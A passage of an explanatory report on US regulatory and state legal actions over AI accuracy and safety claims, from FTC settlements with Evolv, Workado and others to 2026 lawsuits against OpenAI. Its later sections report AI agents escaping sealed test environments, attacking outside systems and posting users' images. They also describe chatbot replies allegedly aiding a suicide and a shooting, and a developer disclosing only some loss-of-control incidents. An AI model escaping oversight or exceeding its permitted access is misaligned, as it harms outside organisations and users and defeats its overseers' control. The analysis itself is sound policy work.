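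The FTC had been investigating Evolv since October 2023, StateScoop reported, and a judge signed the agreed order on December 5, 2024. Evolv did not admit wrongdoing or pay any money. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making performance claims without reliable evidence. Some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could also cancel them, but without a refund.

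The order did not let schools cancel if they had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they already knew how well the scanners worked. That makes sense for false alarms, which any school would notice within a week, but much less for missed weapons, which go unnoticed in ordinary use.

FTC commissioners disagreed about even this modest remedy. After the Supreme Court's 2021 decision about the payday lender, the agency could use this kind of lawsuit only to stop present or future violations. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson thought the right to cancel was "on the very edge of its authority", but accepted it because Evolv was still enforcing contracts it had won with misleading claims. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented from that part of the order because she saw cancellation as compensation, which requires a different legal procedure.

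### Workado, IntelliVision and accessiBe

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised 98.3% accuracy on material from ChatGPT, Claude and other models. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the underlying model came from an undergraduate thesis. Students in Norway had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and posted it online for anyone to use. Workado did not train the model further or test it on the marketing copy its customers submitted. It took its accuracy figure from the students' results on academic text.

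The students had also published results for a mix of human and AI text from outside academia. Their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. The 53.2% and Workado's 98% measure different things, though people often compare them. If both of the students' figures came from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model would have recognised about 96% of the human writing, because 74.5 is roughly the average of 53.2 and 96.

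The FTC's comparison of the tool to a coin toss is therefore a little unfair, since a coin toss would also have labeled half of all human writing as AI-generated. But the comparison is apt for many of Workado's customers, who wanted to know whether their own AI-written copy would pass as human. They would have received false reassurance nearly half the time.

IntelliVision's face recognition software is used in home security panels that open for a registered face. From late 2018 to early 2024, the company advertised it as having "zero gender or racial bias". IntelliVision submitted its algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that tests such software. NIST's published results showed that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies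 Corp*.

IntelliVision also told trade customers that its software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. In December 2023, the software was not in NIST's top 100 on one standard measure of how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. The company advertised that it had trained the software on "millions of faces", but it had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images.

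Much of the evidence against IntelliVision had been on a government website, probably for years, before the FTC acted in December 2024. Public test results help only if somebody compares them with the advertisements. The FTC made its order final in mid-January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). IntelliVision must now have reliable testing before it makes such claims, and must keep records of how many people and images the tests used and of any evidence that contradicts the results.

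The third company, accessiBe, sold a plug-in that it said could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a set of technical standards for making sites usable by people with disabilities. According to the FTC's complaint, accessiBe claimed that one line of code would immediately meet 30% of the requirements and that AI would meet the rest within 48 hours. In a passage quoted by the law firm Fredrikson, the FTC alleged that the tool failed in a number of cases on basics such as menus, headings, tables and images. Fredrikson adds that people have sued scores of companies that used accessiBe over inaccessible websites, so some customers may have paid legal costs as well as the price of the tool.

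The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid articles as independent reviews. The company agreed to pay $1 million, enough to refund about 2,000 yearly subscriptions at the advertised price of $490. The order became final in April 2025. The FTC had warned that January that each violation could cost the company up to $51,744.

### Texas and the "severe" hallucination

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's office. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. For example, a medical summary might list a drug allergy the patient does not have.

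By the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which is more than enough for such a test. But if each check took ten minutes, clinicians would need 50,000 hours to check 300,000 summaries, or about a year's work for 25 people. Another AI model could check them much faster, but the result would then depend on how many errors that model missed.

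Texas filed the settlement in court in late August 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024) and announced it in September. For five years, if Pieces advertises a metric like this, it must either explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it or hire an independent auditor (Fox, *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*).

Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces paid nothing, denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. In a statement quoted by Alder, the company also objected that the agreement contained no mention of safety and that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries.

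The company's objection has merit, because the attorney general called its metrics "likely inaccurate" but did not measure a different rate. The public evidence against Pieces is therefore weaker than in the FTC's cases. But the lack of a common definition also counts against the advertisement, since a hospital could not know what "severe" excluded unless Pieces explained it. The settlement requires Pieces to do so.

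### Why the government could prove these claims

All five companies named something an outsider could count.

| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Payment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Detects all weapons, ignores harmless items | Missed knife; false alarms of up to 50% | None | Inquiry from October 2023, order in December 2024 |
| IntelliVision | Zero gender or racial bias | Unequal error rates in NIST's tests | None | Claims from late 2018, final order in January 2025 |
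| accessiBe | Makes any website meet the guidelines | Websites that still failed | $1 million | On sale from 2019, final order in April 2025 |
| Workado | 98.3% accuracy | 74.5% on mixed non-academic text | None | Claims from November 2022, final order in August 2025 |
| Pieces | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 | State finding that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" | None | Settlement filed in August 2024 |

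Claims that use words like "all", "any" and "zero" are the easiest to refute because one counterexample is enough. Refuting a figure such as 98.3% takes more work because somebody has to test the product on the right material. In Workado's case, the students had already run such a test.

These cases moved faster than the Prevagen case, mainly because the companies settled, as Quincy could have done in 2017. Even so, IntelliVision and accessiBe had been selling their products for roughly six years by the time the orders became final. None of the five companies trains the most capable models, and a company the size of OpenAI could afford to litigate for as long as Quincy did.

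A vaguer word does not always protect the seller. IntelliVision never defined "bias", and Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, did not want the agency to define it either. People disagree about whether an unbiased system must have equal error rates for every group, or whether careful development without intent to discriminate is enough. Ferguson concluded that IntelliVision had to support every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates, because it had left the choice to the buyer. His statement appears in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) and relies on policies the agency adopted in 1984.

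The same reasoning could apply to many AI safety claims. Parents might reasonably take "safe for teenagers" to mean that a chatbot blocks sexual content, or that it will not encourage a suicidal child. A company with evidence only for the first meaning would then be liable for the second. "Our most aligned model" is harder to challenge, because a judge may treat it as puffery.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

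Whether a legal research tool avoids hallucinations depends partly on how "hallucination" is defined. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations for its AI research tool, and Thomson Reuters promised that its products avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted legal content. Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* on just over 200 legal questions they had chosen in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it.

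Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the test questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, on about 43%. Because there were so few questions, the true rate for Lexis+ AI on similar questions could be anywhere from about 12% to 22%. Some questions contained false premises to see whether the tools would accept them, so lawyers probably met fewer errors in daily work.

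LexisNexis's claim could mean only that every linked citation leads to a real document. But a busy lawyer would probably expect "hallucination-free" to mean that each citation also supports the sentence it follows. Under Ferguson's approach, the company would need evidence for both meanings. Neither company appears to have faced an FTC case over these claims.

The results are now out of date because the tools and their underlying models have changed several times. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, ran a broader comparison in October 2025. Three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT each answered about 80% of legal research questions accurately, compared with about 70% for lawyers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had made the boldest promises, did not take part, so their products were not retested.

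Customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for this kind of test, partly because the label "AI" changes how people behave. Kloft, Welsch, Kosch and colleagues (2024) gave people a letter recognition task and told them that an AI would adapt the screen to help or hinder them, though there was no AI. Participants expected to do better with the AI and tended to do so, apparently because they gathered more information before answering. Telling them that it would make them worse did not lower their expectations.

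One laboratory task can't show how a school or hospital would react to a sales pitch, but the finding suggests that a seller's customers could sincerely praise a feature that does nothing, and even get slightly better results with it. Drug researchers use placebo groups because patients can respond the same way to an inactive treatment. The finding also gives reason to doubt that a warning label would fix AI marketing.

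### Rytr and the "suppression of accuracy"

The FTC's view of its powers has changed since these cases began. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews with specific details that the user had not supplied. The final order, in December 2024, banned Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews. On December 22, 2025, the agency set the order aside by a 2–0 vote.

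The FTC set aside the Rytr order because it found that the facts in its own complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the agency had to review all its final orders for such burdens, and this was the first it changed as a result, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The reversal was not very surprising, since Ferguson and Holyoak had voted against the case when the FTC first brought it.

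The FTC objected to what Rytr's customers might do with its tool, and did not accuse the company of exaggerating the tool's accuracy. When the agency dropped the order, it said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and the same administration had finalised the Workado order only four months earlier. Dropping the Rytr order therefore matters less for accuracy claims than for harmful uses of AI. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, expects the agency to want evidence of actual consumer harm before it calls a product unfair.

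In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, after an executive order directed its chairman to issue a policy on AI and deception. The FTC's theory is that users reasonably expect a chatbot to aim for accurate answers. A developer that steers answers towards another goal, such as correcting what it believes are historical injustices, would therefore be deceiving them unless it prominently disclosed this.

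In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. They argue that accuracy is easy to define for a program that diagnoses disease from labelled images, but not for a language model's behaviour as a whole. Developers must choose how a model should answer before it is useful, so in the groups' view there is no neutral version to restore. They also argue that the policy would violate the First Amendment, since no agency could require a newspaper to carry a disclaimer on the grounds that its reporting served an undisclosed ideology. They warn that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science.

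The groups are right that this differs from the Workado case. Workado advertised a percentage that anyone with labelled text could check. An official who decides that a chatbot's account of American history is insufficiently accurate has no such test set. But part of the FTC's theory is sound. If a company advertised a chatbot as an impartial shopping adviser and secretly trained it to recommend its sponsors' products, that would be ordinary deception. The agency can pursue such a case without a new policy, and the advocacy groups accept that it can police marketing claims.

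### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology could pose to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had by then both reported that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems.

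In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

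The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have filed a complaint against either company over the incidents, so the details of its legal theory are still unknown.

A company that told customers its agents could not reach the internet during tests would be vulnerable to a deception case if they could. General assurances about responsible development would be much harder to use as evidence of deception. An unfairness case would depend on injury to consumers, but the break-ins in July mainly affected other organisations. Exposure of private data would be a more promising basis for an unfairness case. If OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites, as the company reportedly disclosed in September, those users had no way to prevent it.

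The companies could also cite the agency's own statements in their defense. When it dropped the Rytr order, its consumer protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". That objection applies less well to the July attacks, because they did happen and the developers' own agents carried them out. But it would probably help the companies defend against a case about what a model might do in future, which is the subject of most claims about alignment.

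### Do these cases teach companies to say less?

Like California's rule on false statements, the five settlements could encourage companies to be vague. Suppose two companies sell chatbots to schools. One tests its product and reports that it gives a harmful answer in 1 of 2,000 conversations with teenagers. The other describes its product as "built with young people in mind". If a child is hurt, the family's lawyers can dispute the first company's figure, but they have almost nothing to dispute in the second company's description. Pieces faces a similar choice, because the easiest way to comply with its settlement is to stop advertising a hallucination rate.

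Schools and shoppers lose nothing if claims like Workado's and IntelliVision's disappear, because Workado had never tested its tool on the kind of text its customers submitted and IntelliVision had no evidence of zero bias. Buyers do lose useful information when a company has done careful tests but withholds the results for fear of a lawsuit. These cases don't directly threaten such a company, because in none of them did the FTC pursue a seller for reporting a sound test that later turned out to be slightly wrong.

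Competition also discourages sellers from staying silent about accuracy. A hospital choosing between two summarising tools will ask for error rates, and a salesperson who has none is at a disadvantage. This pressure is much weaker in the consumer market, where a parent choosing a chatbot has no purchasing department to ask for those figures. Ferguson's approach to "bias" helps consumers a little, because it makes an undefined promise riskier for the seller than a defined one, but it won't help against words so vague that a court treats them as puffery.

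The Workado order has the most useful answer to the problem. The proposed version, described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), required Workado to have evidence for its claims and to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Supplement makers don't have to publish theirs. Under this rule in 2022, Workado would have had to link its 98.3% figure for marketing copy to a test on research abstracts, and any customer who followed the link could have seen the mismatch. So far the requirement applies to one small company, and only because the FTC had already accused it of misleading its customers.

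## State lawsuits over the claim that ChatGPT is safe

Workado and the other companies in those settlements had mostly made claims that an outsider could measure. In 2026, state attorneys general challenged OpenAI, a much larger company, over the vaguer claim that ChatGPT is safe. At least eleven states sued the company between June and November, all accusing it of endangering or misleading the public.

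| Filed in 2026 | State | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | ChatGPT's safety and reliability, especially for minors |
| October 14 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Much the same, with a separate count in Iowa over tests of AI agents |
| October 23 | Texas | Harmful advice and addictiveness for children |
| November 16 | California | Tests of AI agents, and what OpenAI told the public about them |

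A complaint gives only one side's accusations, and none of these cases appears to have reached trial by early December 2026.

### What Florida alleges

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it wants to hold personally liable. The first paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is just "Not so", with a footnote citing OpenAI's web page for parents.

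Florida objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and to a LinkedIn post claiming that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It also objects to advertisements about ChatGPT's abilities. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and other posts promoted it for managing users' healthcare. Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida says the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

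The evidence about testing is the most relevant because it bears on what OpenAI knew when it made these claims. Florida alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google, and gave the model one week of safety evaluation when it needed months. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. One employee told reporters, "We basically failed at the process."

Florida took these accounts mostly from journalists and former employees, so its lawyers will need documents and sworn testimony to prove them. Other facts are easier to establish because OpenAI published them. In April 2025 it acknowledged that GPT-4o's answers had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI also warned in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model could give advice on committing crimes.

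Several of the studies Florida cites provide little evidence about ChatGPT in particular. In one, 90% of chatbot responses supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month, but that figure combines several products. A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is more useful because its researchers posed as teenagers and talked to ChatGPT. They typically got a brief warning and then a detailed plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. But the group published its results in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so the results can't show whether those controls work. Florida objects that parents get alerts only if the child's account is linked to theirs, and even then only in "limited situations".

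Four of the ten counts in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI rely on the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. They cover unfair, unconscionable and deceptive conduct, and the collection of data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Only the deception and fraud counts depend mainly on what OpenAI told people. The state could win on defective design even if OpenAI had never advertised ChatGPT as safe.

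Florida wants damages, a ban on misleading statements about ChatGPT's risks, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The total penalty would depend on what a judge counts as a violation. The maximum would be $1 million if the judge counted 100 misleading posts, or $10 billion if the judge counted a million Florida users.

A federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

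On September 28 Florida went much further, asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The state sought a temporary injunction, which would apply before any trial, so a judge would ordinarily ask whether Florida was likely to win and whether waiting would do irreparable harm. The request fits poorly with the deception count, because the natural remedy for a false claim is to stop the company from making it. To halt development, Florida would have to show that the product or the way OpenAI builds it is itself dangerous.

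### Eight more states, then Texas

A coalition of attorneys general had already asked OpenAI for information by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, a group led by the Iowa Attorney General told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Iowa's October lawsuit includes a separate count over such tests.

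Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints filed on October 14, which share the same lawyers. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. They argue that the company used its nonprofit status, its promises of safety research and the age rating it set for its app (12 or 13 and over) to appear more cautious than it was. They also argue that ChatGPT flatters users and imitates emotion to keep them talking.

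Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Nebraska's attorney general also invokes a state law on age-appropriate design (KVSH, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, 2026). The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Nine days later, Texas filed a similar suit that also names Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

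Separate lawsuits put more pressure on OpenAI than one joint case would. If the company had a 70% chance of winning each of eight independent cases, its chance of winning all eight would be about 6%. The cases rest on the same evidence, so they would probably have similar outcomes, but OpenAI still has to persuade eight courts.

States can afford these lawsuits by hiring private lawyers. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, recommended hiring an outside firm on a contingent fee, meaning the firm takes its payment from whatever the state recovers. This allows a small office to sue a company that Florida values at more than $850 billion. But a firm paid this way has a stronger interest in a large settlement than in good safety rules, so the attorneys general will have to pursue those rules themselves.

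OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. According to the company, users must be at least 13, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

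These figures are reasonable evidence against the suggestion that most teenagers are hooked, but they are much less informative about those at risk. If 2% of teenage users spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it at night.

### California and the sealed test environment

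In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran risky experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

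Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two numbers may not count exactly the same thing. If they do, OpenAI has voluntarily disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knows of.

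In its August report on the break-in, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the incident had not affected customer data or product availability. Those points help limit the harm but do not address the charge that the earlier assurances were untrue. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can seek penalties for misleading statements without proving that any customer lost money.

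The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. This may be partly because the state sued less than seven weeks after the September 30 subpoena.

### Which statements could a court judge?

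The statements in these lawsuits differ greatly in how precisely they can be checked.

| Statement | Likely category | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Puffery, if taken alone | None that anyone could measure |
| "Team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Probably puffery | Little, unless a judge reads it as a promise of accuracy |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Partly testable | Replies to realistic teenage users on the default settings |
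| Advertisements for health and business uses that do not mention errors | Omission | How often errors matter, and whether users already expect them |
| A fifth of computing power for research on controlling advanced AI | Promise | Computing records, and what OpenAI intended when it made the promise |
| Experiments under strict control and constant oversight | Testable | OpenAI's logs, alerts and internal rules |

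California's case over the assurance of constant oversight looks like the strongest deception case, because a judge can compare that assurance with a record of who was watching on a particular day. OpenAI has already published much of that record, including how its staff handled the June alert.

The promise about teenagers is harder to classify. "Helps keep" resembles supplement label wording such as "supports memory", and OpenAI can point out that a seat belt helps keep people safe even though some people die wearing one. But "by default" makes the promise more specific. An expert could test it by opening a thousand accounts with a teenager's age, leaving the settings unchanged, holding realistic conversations and counting the dangerous replies. The parties would then argue about how many dangerous replies it takes to break the promise.

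Florida has made its case harder to prove by alleging that the claim is false. It could have argued that OpenAI lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, as the FTC did with Prevagen. Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of the federal law, so the state could use the same argument. The case would then depend on what tests OpenAI had run on teenage accounts before it published the post, which could largely be established from the company's files.

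Florida alleges, based on press reports, that OpenAI promised the research team 20% of its computing power but provided only 1% to 2%. But OpenAI's original announcement referred to 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, to be used over four years. Even if OpenAI broke its promise, a state would usually need evidence that the company never meant to keep it in order to show deception.

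Vague statements can still matter in combination with specific ones. Massey Energy, a coal company, repeatedly told investors that safety came first and quoted low accident rates. An explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, and a federal judge later refused to dismiss the investors' lawsuit on the grounds that the company's statements were mere puffery. A claim based only on the phrase "core to our mission" would probably be dismissed, but it might survive if the phrase appeared next to a detailed account of tests that OpenAI had cut short.

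### Whether a warning elsewhere is enough

OpenAI can reply that it disclosed ChatGPT's limits. A line under the chat box warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025, on the day the parents of a boy who had died sued the company, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

These disclosures help OpenAI against the charge that it hid ChatGPT's errors. Most adults who use a chatbot have now seen it get something wrong, and a lawyer who cites invented cases in a filing has ignored a fairly well-known risk. Florida's argument that ChatGPT deceives users by saying "I" and using emotional language is even weaker, because few adults who open the app think that a person is typing.

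The disclosures are a much weaker defence for the claim about teenagers. A parent who reads that ChatGPT can make mistakes would think of a wrong date in a history essay, and would be unlikely to guess that it might help a child plan a suicide. Under the FTC's long-standing approach, a company can't correct a misleading headline with a qualification that most people will never see. A blog post about long conversations therefore doesn't correct the LinkedIn post for a parent who saw only the LinkedIn post. Adding "ChatGPT's protections for teens can weaken in long conversations" to the same post would have made the advertisement much less appealing, but it would have given OpenAI a good defence.

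### Did ChatGPT cause the deaths?

The states' deception counts do not require proof that ChatGPT killed anyone. But claims of negligence and defective design require proof that ChatGPT caused the harm, as do most of the private suits.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Florida quotes at length, alleges that the chatbot helped him plan his death and wrote a suicide note for him. When he considered leaving something out so that his family would find it and stop him, the chatbot allegedly urged him not to. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years earlier, and that he had violated the company's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

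Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give terrible answers in between. The transcripts should show what ChatGPT wrote, but a jury would also have to decide whether Adam would have lived if it had ended the conversation or alerted someone. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, except when the defendant had custody of the person or drove them to suicide. His parents would argue that these exceptions should also cover a product that encourages a suicidal boy.

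Florida's list of deaths is weak evidence of how dangerous ChatGPT is overall. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a third of them had used ChatGPT, about 16,000 of its users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone. The FDA's injury reports about multivitamins have the same problem. But the individual ChatGPT cases are more informative than most supplement reports, because transcripts can show word by word what the product contributed.

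In a shooting, another person's crime comes between ChatGPT's answers and the harm. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Florida alleges that ChatGPT had discussed with him how many victims would attract national attention and, minutes before the attack, explained how to operate his pistol. OpenAI could respond that he already had the gun and could have found the information with a search engine. The state's better argument is that a search engine answers each question separately, while ChatGPT had his earlier questions as context and allegedly kept helping. Prosecutors who read the gunman's chats also opened a criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

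Public nuisance law lets a state sue over a condition that harms the community, so the state partly avoids having to prove each individual case. Judges disagree about whether the law applies to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid marketing because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far. California's courts have been more receptive. They upheld a nuisance ruling against former makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but the case took 19 years.

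### Section 230 and free speech

Courts have rejected many lawsuits against internet companies because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a dangerous diet on Facebook, an injured reader generally can't sue Facebook as though it had written the post.

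Section 230 fits ChatGPT badly because no other person wrote its replies. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information, and OpenAI built and trained the system that composes the replies. OpenAI could argue that they derive from other people's text and the user's prompts, and this argument would be stronger when ChatGPT simply quotes a website it has found. The law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have both said that it does not cover generative AI, though their view does not bind judges. In any case, Section 230 does not protect OpenAI's own advertisements.

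The free speech defence is stronger, at least against the counts that attack what ChatGPT tells people. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it, because product liability law covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book. A chatbot's wrong answer about mushrooms looks rather similar, but ChatGPT answers a particular person, who may have just described a plan to die, whereas a book has the same words for every reader. People can be held responsible for what they say to someone in that state. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence.

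The most useful ruling about a chatbot came in a private lawsuit against another company, Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following intense conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let Garcia pursue product liability claims about the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and judges in other cases are free to disagree with it.

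California's courts have grouped many of the private suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding. By October, the legal group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints in that proceeding and had just added four more. An early ruling there on Section 230 or free speech would affect many families at once, and the states' lawyers would certainly cite it.

The free speech defence does little to protect misleading advertisements, as POM's case showed, but it could be a serious obstacle to Florida's request to keep ChatGPT from minors altogether. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because children have free speech rights too. Banning minors from a tool that many of them use for homework would face the same objection, although requiring better age checks or parental alerts would be easier to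 defend.

### What the states won from Meta

The attorneys general have reason to think that coordinated suits work. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state, as Levy describes. Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement is much larger than any in the supplement cases but equals only about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

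The case against Meta moved slowly. A group of states announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021, and dozens of them sued in October 2023. Meta agreed to change its products in a settlement that came almost five years after the investigation began and about sixteen years after Instagram's launch. States have moved faster against OpenAI. Florida sued three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and the eight other states sued four months after news of their joint investigation. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sees a new willingness among attorneys general to act quickly against AI developers. But the lawsuits could still take years, and AI products change so fast that a court could spend that time examining a model that OpenAI has already withdrawn.

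Meta's settlement also binds only Meta, because a court that approves a settlement can't impose its terms on a competitor that never signed it or had a chance to defend itself. Meta quickly urged its rivals to adopt similar measures, presumably because it did not want to be the only company with stricter rules. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, had already called for policies that apply to the entire industry, "not just one company".

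He has an obvious interest in saying so, since a general law might take years to pass and could be weaker than a court order. But he is right that these suits are limited. According to the states, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. Even a complete victory over OpenAI would not restrict the other chatbots, and a teenager who disliked the new restrictions could quickly switch to one of them.

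Four nonprofit groups have tried to get around this by suing five companies at once. On November 12 they filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. They are suing under the same statute as California's attorney general, but unlike him, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. They would also have to prove their case against each company separately, and the suit would not cover developers founded after it was filed.

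## Review before sale: supplement notices and AI proposals

The state lawsuits against OpenAI began years after people started using ChatGPT. A regulator that examined products before sale could in principle stop a dangerous one earlier. Supplement law has one such step, for new ingredients, but many companies seem to skip it.

### The 75-day notice

A new dietary ingredient is one that no company sold in a US supplement before October 15, 1994. Before using one, a company must usually send the FDA a notice and wait 75 days. According to the FDA's *New Dietary Ingredient (NDI) Notification Process*, the notice must explain why the company concluded that the supplement "will reasonably be expected to be safe" when people use it as the label suggests.

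The FDA can give four answers, which Cara Welch, then head of its supplement office, described at an industry meeting covered in NutraIngredients' *DSHEA at 30* (2024):

- It acknowledges the notice without objecting, in what companies call a "good day" letter.
- It tells the company that the notice is incomplete.
- It objects to the evidence about the ingredient's identity or safety.
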